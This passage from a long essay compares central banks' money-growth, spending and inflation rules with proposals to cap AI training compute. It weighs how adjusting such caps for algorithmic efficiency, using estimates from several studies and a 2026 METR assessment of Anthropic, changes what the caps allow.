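In ten of the eleven misses, money grew too fast. The count is slightly low because Beyer and colleagues treat 1981 as a success, although money grew by 3.5%, below the range of 4 to 7%. *German Monetary Targeting* counts that year as a miss.

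Inflation averaged 2.6% in the years when the Bundesbank missed its money growth target and 3.4% in the years when it hit it. The bank was more willing to let money grow quickly when inflation was low, so these averages do not show that missing the target reduced inflation. In *What Does the Bundesbank Target?*, Bernanke and Mihov (1996) found that between 1975 and 1990, money growth was about 0.9 points lower relative to its target for each percentage point by which inflation exceeded the bank's projection.

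Sometimes the bank could not easily have hit the target. After German reunification, short-term interest rates rose above long-term ones, and savers moved money into time deposits, which counted toward M3. Higher interest rates, the bank's usual means of slowing money growth, now tended to speed it up. In 1992 M3 grew by 9.4%, against a target range of 3.5 to 5.5%.

### Targets as a way of explaining policy

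The Bundesbank's defenders reply that hitting the target was never the main purpose. In late 1974 the German economy was weakening and the bank wanted to ease policy, but unions were still winning wage increases of 10% or more. According to a paper published by the European Central Bank, the Bundesbank did not want easier money to encourage higher wage demands. It announced that money would grow by about 8% in 1975, which was faster than the 6% of 1974 but still showed unions and employers that there was a limit.

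From then on, the bank published the inflation rate it would tolerate along with each target. It lowered this rate from 3.5% in 1982 to 2% in 1985. When it missed a target, it had to explain why the miss did not threaten its aim of keeping inflation to that rate. Issing and other Bundesbank officials valued this duty to explain more than hitting the targets. The Fed also had to report its misses to Congress, but its targets came without a stated inflation goal against which people could judge its explanations.

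If this account is right, the Bundesbank's success is evidence for having a public inflation goal and explaining departures from it, but only weak evidence for holding money growth to a fixed path. Bernanke and Mihov asked whether the Bundesbank would raise interest rates if money grew faster than expected but the inflation forecast stayed the same. They built twelve-month forecasts of money growth and inflation and compared them with the rate at which the Bundesbank lent to commercial banks. Money growth had a small but detectable effect on that rate, and over longer periods the inflation forecast explained far more of its movement. They concluded that the Bundesbank was mainly targeting inflation.

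Beyer and colleagues disagree. They calculated how a central bank would set interest rates if it cared about money growth as well as inflation and output, and found that the Bundesbank's decisions followed a similar pattern. In *Comment on "Opting Out of the Great Inflation"* (2013), Benjamin Friedman objected that a bank that ignored money growth could have produced the same pattern. When people suddenly want to hold more money for reasons unrelated to prices or output, only a bank that cares about money growth should raise interest rates. Most of the tests left out these shocks to money demand.

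When Benjamin Friedman added the shocks, the Bundesbank seemed to have lowered interest rates in response, which neither theory predicts. Beyer and colleagues then estimated the shocks with a different money demand equation and found that the bank had raised rates, as their theory predicts. Benjamin Friedman calls this result fragile because it depends on the choice of equation. He accepts other evidence that the Bundesbank raised interest rates when money was above target, but points out that this does not show the response kept inflation low.

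The two sides also disagree about what it means to allow for shifts in money demand. Beyer and colleagues credit the Bundesbank because it seems to have recognized most of these shifts as they happened and largely ignored them. Benjamin Friedman answers that a bank that correctly adjusted for every shift would in effect be targeting prices and output, and its money target would have no content.

There are other explanations for Germany's low inflation. Hyperinflation in 1923 and a currency reform in 1948 had wiped out people's savings, and the public strongly supported an independent central bank. In 1956, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer attacked a rise in interest rates, the press and the public sided with the bank. Benjamin Friedman also questions how complete the success was, since German unemployment went from well below the American rate to well above it. He cites research that attributes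 part of this change to the policies that brought inflation down.

Switzerland had a similar record, with inflation averaging 3.3% between 1960 and 1998, compared with 3.1% in Germany and 4.4% in the United States. Its central bank followed a strategy like Germany's but paid more attention to narrower monetary aggregates. The two banks did well with different definitions of money, which suggests that the definition mattered less than something they had in common, but two countries are too few to show what that was.

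### The surge of 2020 and 2021

During the Covid-19 pandemic, money growth again seemed to predict inflation. American M2 grew at annual rates above 20% for much of 2020 and well above 10% in 2021. Ireland found no comparable growth in data going back to 1960, even in the 1970s. Inflation followed, with US consumer prices rising 9.1% in the year to June 2022.

The size of the inflation was much harder to infer from the monetary figures. When Ireland wrote, in April 2022, M2 was over 36% higher than at the end of 2019. If velocity had not changed, total spending would have risen by the same percentage. It rose by much less because people held on to the money, which made velocity fall sharply.

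Data from one country cannot isolate the effect of money from everything else that happened in the pandemic, so the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, compared countries. Its *Does money growth help explain the recent inflation surge?* (2023) found that inflation rose more where money had grown faster. In an update, *Money growth and the post-pandemic inflation surge*, Borio, Hofmann and Zakrajšek calculated what they call excess money growth by subtracting each country's real growth from its money growth in 2020. They then compared it with average inflation in 2021 and 2022. Across about 30 economies, an extra percentage point of excess money growth was associated with roughly one extra percentage point of inflation.

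Much of that result came from Argentina and Turkey, which had very high inflation. Without them, an extra percentage point of money growth was associated with only 0.34 points of extra inflation. The link was still statistically strong, and it remained when the BIS economists allowed for the size of government deficits and the speed of each country's recovery.

Money growth also contained information that professional forecasters had missed. They underestimated inflation by more in countries where money had grown faster. Excluding Argentina and Turkey, each extra percentage point of money growth added about 0.15 percentage points to the error.

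Borio and colleagues then moved the comparison forward a year, to money growth in 2021 and inflation in 2022 and 2023. The link was still there when the sample included Argentina and Turkey, but without them it was no longer statistically significant, and money growth no longer helped to predict the forecasters' errors.

The authors think this is because money matters more when inflation is high. In data from 1951 to 2021, they found that excess money growth and inflation moved one for one over ten-year periods, but only in countries and decades with high inflation. Most prices rise together when inflation is high, but when it is low, most price changes come from particular industries, such as a rise in oil prices or a fall in electronics prices, and have little to do with the total amount of money.

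### Decades and single years

Ireland measured the correlation between American money growth and inflation, averaging both over longer and longer periods. A correlation of 1 would mean they moved exactly in step, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Averaged over | 1959–1989 | 1990–2019 | 1990–2019, adjusted for velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.22 | −0.36 | 0.46 |
| 3 years | 0.47 | −0.39 | 0.47 |
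| 5 years | 0.76 | −0.37 | 0.39 |
| 10 years | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.49 |

Before 1990 the link was weak from year to year but very strong over a decade. After 1990, when inflation was low, it disappeared even over a decade. To recover it, Ireland used a method he had developed with Belongia, which multiplies M2 by an estimate of trend velocity and updates the estimate as new figures arrive.

The adjusted figures are less impressive than they look. Money multiplied by actual velocity equals total spending, which naturally rises when prices do. The more closely the estimated trend follows actual velocity, the more the adjusted figure resembles total spending. Ireland uses no future data, but his trend includes current velocity, and therefore current spending. Thirty years also contain only three separate decades, which is very little evidence for a ten-year correlation.

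The link between money and spending can be close over decades but poor from year to year, because a one-time change in velocity has less effect on average growth over a longer period. Suppose that money grows steadily and velocity falls by 10% in one year, then stays at its new level. Spending that year is 10% below the plan, but average spending growth over ten years is only about one percentage point a year lower. If money is growing by 50% a year, inflation will be high with or without the 10% fall. But a central bank that wants 2% inflation cannot ignore a 10% error or wait a decade for it to average out.

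Both defenders and critics of money targets accept that money growth is an imperfect guide. The Bundesbank regarded the link between money and prices as reliable over the medium and long term, but did not expect it to hold from quarter to quarter, or sometimes over longer periods. Borio and colleagues think money growth can be useful to central banks that interpret it with judgment. In an interview reproduced by the Mercatus Center, Friedman said the Fed had been right to stop relying mainly on M2 in the early 1990s. When the interviewer suggested that the relationship between money and spending had broken down, he replied, "It has always been a very loose relationship."

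## Rules that allow for changing velocity, 1983 to 2026

If velocity changes permanently, a fixed growth rule for money stays wrong until someone changes it. Since the early 1980s, economists have proposed two solutions. A central bank can keep a money rule but adjust it as velocity changes, or it can stop targeting money and target spending or inflation directly.

### McCallum's rule

Bennett McCallum, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that critics of monetary rules were objecting to constant growth rather than to rules in general. In *The Case for Rules in the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (1987) he argued that a rule can respond to events, as long as the central bank designs a formula once and then applies it every quarter. He wanted the formula to set something the bank could control accurately, which excluded M1, and to work even if banking technology and regulation kept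 changing.

He chose the monetary base, which is currency plus bank reserves (Friedman's high-powered money). The version of the rule in *Alternative Monetary Policy Rules* (McCallum, 2000) is

base growth = target spending growth − average velocity growth + ½ × (target spending growth − latest spending growth)

Velocity here is spending divided by the monetary base, and the average covers the past four years. For the United States, McCallum set the target at 5% to allow for 2% inflation and 3% real growth. The velocity term adjusts for lasting changes in how much base money people and banks want to hold. The last term responds to booms and recessions.

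Suppose velocity has been rising by 2% a year, so base growth of 3% produces spending growth of 5%. Velocity then starts to fall by 1% a year, a change of three percentage points. The table compares a fixed 3% rule with McCallum's, assuming that base growth affects spending at once and has no effect on velocity.

| Year after the change | Spending growth, fixed rule (%) | Base growth, McCallum's rule (%) | Spending growth, McCallum's rule (%) |
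|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Under the fixed rule, spending after four years is about 11% below its original path, and the gap keeps growing. Under McCallum's rule, spending is about 4% below the path, and the gap stops growing. Without the rule's last term, the shortfall would be about 6%. The rule never makes up the lost 4% because it targets a growth rate and does not correct for past misses, much like the Federal Reserve's practice of base drift.

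McCallum's 1987 version did correct past misses because it aimed at a path for the level of spending. *Evaluating McCallum's Rule When Monetary Policy Matters* (1996) tested the rule in three very different models of the economy. It found that the rule reduced inflation but could cause instability, and recommended responding to spending growth instead of the level of spending.

McCallum tested his 1987 rule by simulating the US economy from 1954 to 1985, using a simple equation that linked spending to the monetary base. Spending typically stayed within about 2% of its target path. The best constant growth rate for the base gave a typical error of 3.6%, but nobody could have known in 1954 that this rate would be −1.6% a year. Holding the base constant, which would have been a plausible guess, gave an error of about 22%. *Base Money Rules in the UK* reported similarly good results from simulations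 of Britain between 1960 and 1994, with much lower inflation and no greater swings in output.

Hess, Small and Brayton, economists at the Federal Reserve, were less impressed. Their 1993 paper, *Nominal Income Targeting with the Monetary Base as Instrument*, found that base velocity had gone through a change much like the one in the example. Around 1982, its trend shifted from growth of 2% a year to a decline of 0.4% a year, and the four-year average did not fully reflect the shift until 1988. When they extended one of McCallum's models to 1992, the typical error rose from 2% to 5%. McCallum's own calculation gave 2.8%, and Hess and colleagues traced the difference mainly to revised output figures.

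They also found that base growth no longer had a detectable effect on spending after 1982. This is a more serious problem than a slow average, because better estimates of velocity would not help if changing the base had little effect on spending. Thirty years later, Ireland (2023), in *Bennett McCallum*, was still asking whether the base was related to spending, and whether it ever had been.

The length of the average is a compromise, because nobody knows in advance whether a change in velocity will last. A shorter average picks up lasting changes sooner but also reacts more to temporary ones. The Market Monetarist's *The McCallum Rule and 25 Years of Euro-Area Monetary Policy* (2025) uses a ten-year average for the broad aggregate M3 and treats the result as a benchmark rather than an instruction. A compute limit that adjusted for past growth in algorithmic efficiency would involve the same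 choice.

### Targeting spending directly

A central bank that targets nominal spending, which equals money times velocity, does not need to estimate velocity separately or know why it changed. If people decide to hold more money and spending starts to fall, the bank eases policy until spending is back on target.

The British economist James Meade proposed targeting nominal income in his 1977 Nobel lecture. *Nominal income targets* (Bean, 2013) adds that the journalist Samuel Brittan argued in 1981 that monetarists had wanted to control spending all along. Early in his career, Milton Friedman was sympathetic to varying money growth to offset changes in velocity. According to the Mercatus Center, he gave up the idea in the 1950s because he feared that the adjustments would take effect too late.

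A spending target also handles some shocks better than a strict inflation target. Suppose a rise in oil prices pushes the price level up by 2% and output down by 2%. Spending is roughly unchanged, so the central bank does nothing. Under a strict inflation target, it would have to reduce demand while output was already falling.

But the bank needs timely data, and spending figures arrive later than price figures. Statisticians also revise the spending figures. Bean, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, found that between 1993 and 2009 the average revision to British spending growth was one percentage point. A bank with a 5% target that saw reported growth of 4% could easily be on target already.

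The central bank also needs a way to steer spending, which it influences only indirectly and after a delay. Sumner, a leading advocate of spending targets, proposes that the bank adjust policy until financial markets forecast the right amount of spending. In *Bean on NGDPLT*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion, he argues that revisions to past data are not a problem for a bank that targets a forecast.

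This helps only if the forecasts are good. Bean calculated that the Bank of England's forecasts since 1997, apart from those made in 2009, always implied spending growth of 4% to 5% one or two years ahead. Actual growth fell to about −5% in the recession of 2008 and 2009. Market forecasts might have been better, but the collapse was so sudden that Bean thought no policy could have prevented it.

A spending target can also become unsuitable if the economy's sustainable growth rate drifts. If that rate falls from 3% to 1%, spending growth of 5% will produce 4% inflation instead of 2%. Bean suspected that something like this had happened in Britain after the financial crisis. He thought the right response would be to lower the target, though it would be hard to judge by how much.

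Some supporters of spending targets want to target the level of spending, so that the central bank has to make up for past misses. Ireland (2022) argues that this would have guided the Federal Reserve better both when the pandemic began and when inflation rose afterwards. In Britain in 2013, however, spending was more than 15% below its pre-crisis trend, so returning to that trend would have required years of unusually rapid growth. The BBC's *A new target for the Bank of England?* observed that policymakers have considered spending targets for decades but have hardly ever wanted to adopt one.

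### The Taylor rule and inflation targets

The rule that most influenced central banks left out money altogether. The Stanford economist John Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed this formula for the federal funds rate:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above its trend, and it is negative in a recession. The first 2 is the interest rate, after inflation, that Taylor assumed would neither stimulate nor restrain the economy. The second is the inflation target.

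When inflation is 2% and output is on trend, the rule sets the interest rate at 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the rate goes up to 7%. The rate rises by more than inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms, which Canada's M1 target had not guaranteed.

Poole's analysis implies that shifts in money demand do not disturb spending when the central bank sets an interest rate. Taylor cited a comparison of nine economic models in which interest-rate rules that responded to prices and output did better than rules that responded to the money supply. His formula closely matched what the Federal Reserve did between 1987 and 1992, except after the stock market crash of 1987.

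Several countries adopted inflation targets, starting with New Zealand in 1990, Canada in 1991 and Britain in 1992. An inflation target sets a goal but doesn't prescribe a formula for reaching it. Officials forecast inflation and change interest rates when the forecast is above or below the target. *A Perspective on Inflation Targeting* (Bernanke, 2003) traces the approach mainly to the practices of the German and Swiss central banks.

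Both approaches avoid velocity, but a central bank using either still has to judge how much the economy can produce. Taylor later argued that his rule would have prevented the high inflation of the 1970s because it would have set interest rates well above their actual level. Athanasios Orphanides's *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000) repeated the calculation using only figures the government had published at the time. With those figures, the rule gave interest rates close to the ones the Federal Reserve had chosen.

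Most of the difference came from the output gap. In 1969 the official figures put output about two percentage points further below potential than later estimates did. By 1975 the error was more than ten points, enough to lower the rule's interest rate by over five points. Some of the error came from figures for actual output that statisticians later revised upward. Much of the rest came from optimism about potential output. In 1970 the government thought the economy could grow by 4.3% a year, close to the average growth rate of the previous two decades, but growth averaged 2.8% from 1970 to 1998. Officials cut their estimate in steps and did not reach 3% until 1979.

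A constant error in the output gap causes permanently higher inflation under the Taylor rule. Suppose output is at its potential, but officials believe it is 6% below. The gap term lowers the interest rate by three points. Inflation can settle only when the inflation term raises the rate by three points, which happens when inflation is six points above target:

½ × (8 − 2) − ½ × 6 = 0

So inflation stays at 8%, although the central bank is following its rule exactly and aiming for 2%.

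McCallum replied that this was an argument against using the output gap, not against rules in general. Economists disagree on how to measure the gap even with hindsight. He showed that one popular statistical method puts US output back on trend by 1934, as if the Great Depression had hardly happened. His own rule needs only an estimate of long-run growth. If the Federal Reserve had assumed growth of 4.3% under it when the true figure was 2.8%, inflation would have been about 1.5 points above its goal. That error is substantial but much smaller than the six points in the Taylor rule example.

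### Money as a cross-check

The European Central Bank (ECB), which took charge of monetary policy for the euro area in 1999, tried to use some of the information in monetary figures without having to hit a target for them. Bordo describes its strategy as having two pillars. Officials monitored monetary aggregates for long-run risks to price stability and used ordinary economic forecasts for the short to medium term. Issing, who designed much of the strategy after leaving the Bundesbank, saw money as a way to check the conclusions officials drew from other evidence.

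In 2003 the ECB reversed the order of the pillars, putting economic analysis first. Its 2021 strategy review replaced them with an integrated assessment. The bank now studies money and credit mainly to see how its policy is reaching the economy and whether the financial system is sound.

Bordo thinks the money growth of 2020 and 2021 was a clear warning of inflation that central banks ignored. But he recalls that the Shadow Open Market Committee, a group of monetarist economists who monitor the Federal Reserve, wrongly predicted a return of inflation in the 1980s. A central bank that uses money as a cross-check therefore has to decide which warnings to believe. Borio and colleagues found that money matters more when inflation is high, which helps somewhat, but inflation was still low in 2020.

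### Credibility and constrained discretion

In 1977, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* showed that a seemingly strong argument against policy rules overlooked the public's expectations, as *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains. Economists had long suspected that a rule could never be better than discretion, because officials could choose any good policy the rule recommended without being bound by it.

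McCallum gives a simple version of their reasoning. A central bank dislikes inflation, but it also believes that creating more money than people expect will temporarily reduce unemployment. Suppose, for illustration, that its cost is

cost = m² − 4 × (m − e)

where m is money growth and e is the growth people expect, both measured as percentages above the rate that keeps prices stable.

| Money growth chosen | Cost if people expect 0% | Cost if people expect 2% |
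|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 8 |
| 2% | −4 | 4 |

Whatever people expect, the bank does better by choosing 2% inflation. People learn to expect 2%, so it no longer surprises them. The bank ends up with a loss of 4 because inflation is higher and unemployment is no lower. If it could commit to 0% and people believed it, the loss would be 0. Officials who make the best decision each time therefore get a worse result than officials who follow a rule.

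The same difficulty affects a target for the level of spending. After a deep recession, the bank has to promise low interest rates and some extra inflation later, so that people spend more now. Once the economy has recovered, the bank has good reason to break that promise. In a simulation by Bean, a bank that could bind itself to the promise kept interest rates at zero for over six years, while a bank that couldn't bind itself raised them after about four. A formal mandate to restore the level of spending produced results in between.

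McCallum thought this temptation explained why prices had risen so much since 1950 in countries where nobody wanted inflation. By 1985 the British pound had lost more than 90% of its 1950 value. Under the metal-based currencies of the nineteenth century, prices had ended up roughly where they began. Orphanides's results suggest another explanation for the inflation of the 1970s, that officials were trying to control it but misjudged the economy. A binding commitment would remove the temptation but not the misjudgment. Officials did better than the Taylor rule in 1976, when the Federal Reserve kept interest rates about two points above what the rule implied on the published data. The following January the government cut its estimate of potential output by 4%, which would have justified the higher rates.

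Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, offered a compromise in *"Constrained Discretion" and Monetary Policy* (2003). Under constrained discretion, a central bank commits firmly to price stability but uses its judgment to respond to shocks. It can therefore change its methods when, as AIER puts it, financial innovation makes "a previously sound rule unsound."

With an inflation target, the public loses an easy way to check whether officials have kept their promise. Anyone can compare published money growth figures with an announced rate, but the effect of a decision on inflation appears only a year or two later, and people then have to judge the central bank's explanation. British inflation averaged 3.1% in the six years before Bean's speech, against a target of 2%. Bean blamed a fall in the pound, higher energy prices and tax changes, and defended the decision not to offset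 them fully. He also worried that after so many misses people would stop believing the Bank took its target seriously.

Taylor wanted officials to use judgment in applying a rule, but to keep the same rule for at least several years so people could learn to rely on it. Clerc recounts in *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate* that in 2016 Taylor and other economists supported legislation to make the Federal Reserve choose a rule and justify any departure from it. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) cites research that found better economic results in periods when policy stayed close to a rule. But there have been only a few such periods, and a rule may be easier to follow when the economy is calm.

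Hetzel argues that a central bank can also earn credibility without publishing a formula, by behaving consistently. He thinks the Federal Reserve did this under Volcker and Greenspan, although it talked about discretion in public. It first had to win over bond investors who had lost money in the inflation of the 1970s. For years they pushed up long-term interest rates whenever strong growth made them doubt the Fed's resolve.

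## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency, 2020 to 2026

Regulators who wanted a compute limit to allow for rising efficiency could copy McCallum's rule, which adjusted money growth for the average change in velocity over the past four years. McCallum could calculate velocity from official figures for money and spending, but no government publishes figures for effective compute, so regulators would depend on researchers' estimates of efficiency growth. Recent central estimates range from about a doubling to a ninefold rise each year.

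### Estimates from text prediction

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to language models from 2012 to 2023. Leaving out some detail, it is

loss = A / (N × nᵗ)^α + B / (D × dᵗ)^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since a starting date. Each year, better methods multiply the effective number of parameters by n and the effective amount of text by d. The other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows by a factor of n × d a year. If n were 1.4 and d were 2, a developer could reach the same loss a year later with 1/2.8 of the compute.

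"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or yearly growth of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Pooling the ten versions of the formula that predicted best hardly changed the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

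The uncertainty arises partly because developers usually adopted new methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The paper also warns against compounding the yearly rate over long periods. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no pair of models in the paper's data shows a gain that large.

They looked for a change in the rate of efficiency growth by comparing models from before and after various dates. Growth seemed slightly faster after each date, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of acceleration.

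### Estimates from benchmark scores

In December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measures progress by test results instead of text prediction. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama series, because models in the same generation share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore keep capability constant while reducing the natural logarithm of compute by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each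 year, which cuts compute by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

The result depends heavily on which generation supplies k:

| Generation used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly growth in efficiency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |

If k is low, extra compute explains little of developers' progress, and the calculation attributes the rest to better methods. The paper calls the Llama 3.1 figure suspect but includes it for lack of a strong reason to exclude it. The central estimate rises from sixfold to ninefold if it is based on the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models.

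The 2.8-fold estimate of 2024 and the sixfold estimate of 2025 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that efficiency growth sped up. Ho and colleagues counted only improvements in pretraining, while benchmark scores come from finished models and so also reflect better fine-tuning and reasoning training. The Federal Reserve's redefinition of M1 similarly raised measured money growth for 1979 from 5.5% to 7.9%. The confidence intervals of the two efficiency estimates also overlap, and Whitfill and colleagues, who used a third method, got about 3.5-fold. To show an acceleration, researchers would have to apply one method to both periods.

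### Gains that depend on scale

Both estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models with old and new methods. Most of the improvements tested each saved less than half of the compute, and saved about the same proportion at every scale.

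The main exception was the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers was 352-fold.

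They estimated total progress from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Changes whose benefits grow with scale accounted for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. They extrapolated far beyond their largest model, which had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the estimated rate at which LSTMs improve with compute would change the result considerably.

If a method's benefit grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise even when nobody invents anything. The paper gives the example of a company that trains ever larger transformers with a technique called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The technique needs half as much compute as ordinary transformers at every scale, so efficiency relative to them doesn't grow after the company adopts it. Efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases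 with each larger training run. Regulators who adjusted a limit for efficiency growth would first have to choose which comparison to use.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how scale-dependent algorithms could affect an efficiency estimate based on more recent models. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company had used only 10²⁵ operations with the 2026 methods, matching the result with the 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵, so efficiency at that scale rose only 2.5-fold. Regulators who used the larger figure to set a strict limit would overestimate how fast models could improve under it. Davidson guesses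 that the error is small when companies compare new methods with those of a few months earlier.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Suppose regulators want effective compute to grow no more than sixfold a year. They believe efficiency triples each year, so they let training compute double. If efficiency actually grows sixfold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year even though every developer obeys the limit.

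| Years after the limit begins | Effective compute if efficiency triples | Effective compute if efficiency grows sixfold | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 2× |
| 2 | 36 | 144 | 4× |
| 3 | 216 | 1,728 | 8× |

Regulators would have to stop training compute from growing to bring growth in effective compute back to sixfold a year. Even then, effective compute would stay at eight times its original path, much as the money supply stayed above its path when the Federal Reserve started each new target from the level it had overshot to. Developers would have to cut their training runs to an eighth of their current size, the size they were when the limit began, to return to the path by the end of the fourth year.

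The table applies four estimates of efficiency growth to the 2023 proposal for a limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude (58%) a year, to show how much the choice of estimate matters. The last column gives the share of effective compute growth, measured in orders of magnitude, that comes from training compute, which the regulators control.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute under the limit | Share from training compute |
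|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 3.3× | 38% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 4.5× | 31% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 5.5× | 27% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 9.5× | 20% |

The limit would still slow growth in effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite research showing that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. A limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would cut that growth by two-thirds. If efficiency kept growing as before, growth in effective compute would fall by 30% to 44%, depending on the estimate of efficiency growth.

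### Evidence of faster progress in 2026

These calculations assume a constant rate of efficiency growth, but recent evidence suggests it may be rising. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

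The estimate relies mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

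Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If so, efficiency must be growing faster, at least in the broad sense that includes better reinforcement learning. METR did not publish a rate of efficiency growth, but its figures allow a rough estimate.

If Anthropic's training compute had been growing fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, its effective compute would have been growing 12-fold. The index rises by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by ten, so an index rising twice as fast would imply that effective compute was growing 12 × 12, or 144-fold, a year. With training compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold. It would have to grow about eightfold if the index were rising 1.4 times as fast, and about fourfold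 if the index were rising 1.1 times as fast.

The calculation assumes that the index still responds to effective compute as it used to, but new training methods may have changed that relationship. Even if they haven't, a modest disagreement about how to analyze benchmarks determines whether regulators would need to correct a compute limit slightly or replace it.

Outsiders cannot easily settle such a disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR and Anthropic also interpreted earlier data differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

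How long the acceleration lasts depends partly on its cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI systems helping with the research, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI is the main cause, each generation of models could speed up work on the next, and regulators would have to keep tightening a compute limit.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024: Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score rose by 90%, around the time that companies began to train models to reason. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's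 rate of progress did not show a similar change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled. If so, Anthropic's acceleration would be a one-time shift to a faster rate, which regulators could account for with a single correction.

Goldfeld had much the same difficulty with the missing money of the 1970s, when he could not tell whether a change in money demand was temporary, permanent or still going on. A capability index can at least show a change quickly. In simulations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when the simulated rate had not changed, its method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

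### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these models set new performance records. Posts in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, add that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. One reader points out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

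A growth limit on compute might therefore have done little to slow many of these models. By a widely used estimate, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. A limit of 58% growth a year from that level would have allowed about 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026. Many of the year's Claude models would probably have complied, because they used considerably less than 10²⁶. This fourfold increase in compute explains only a small part of recent progress. With the average k from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it would raise a model's capability score by about 0.23, while the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was 1.05.

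The LessWrong proposal itself would have been much stricter, because its lower starting point leaves only 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for 2026.

The disclosure also affects laws that apply only to models above a fixed amount of compute. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold at that level could miss some highly capable models. He added that the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

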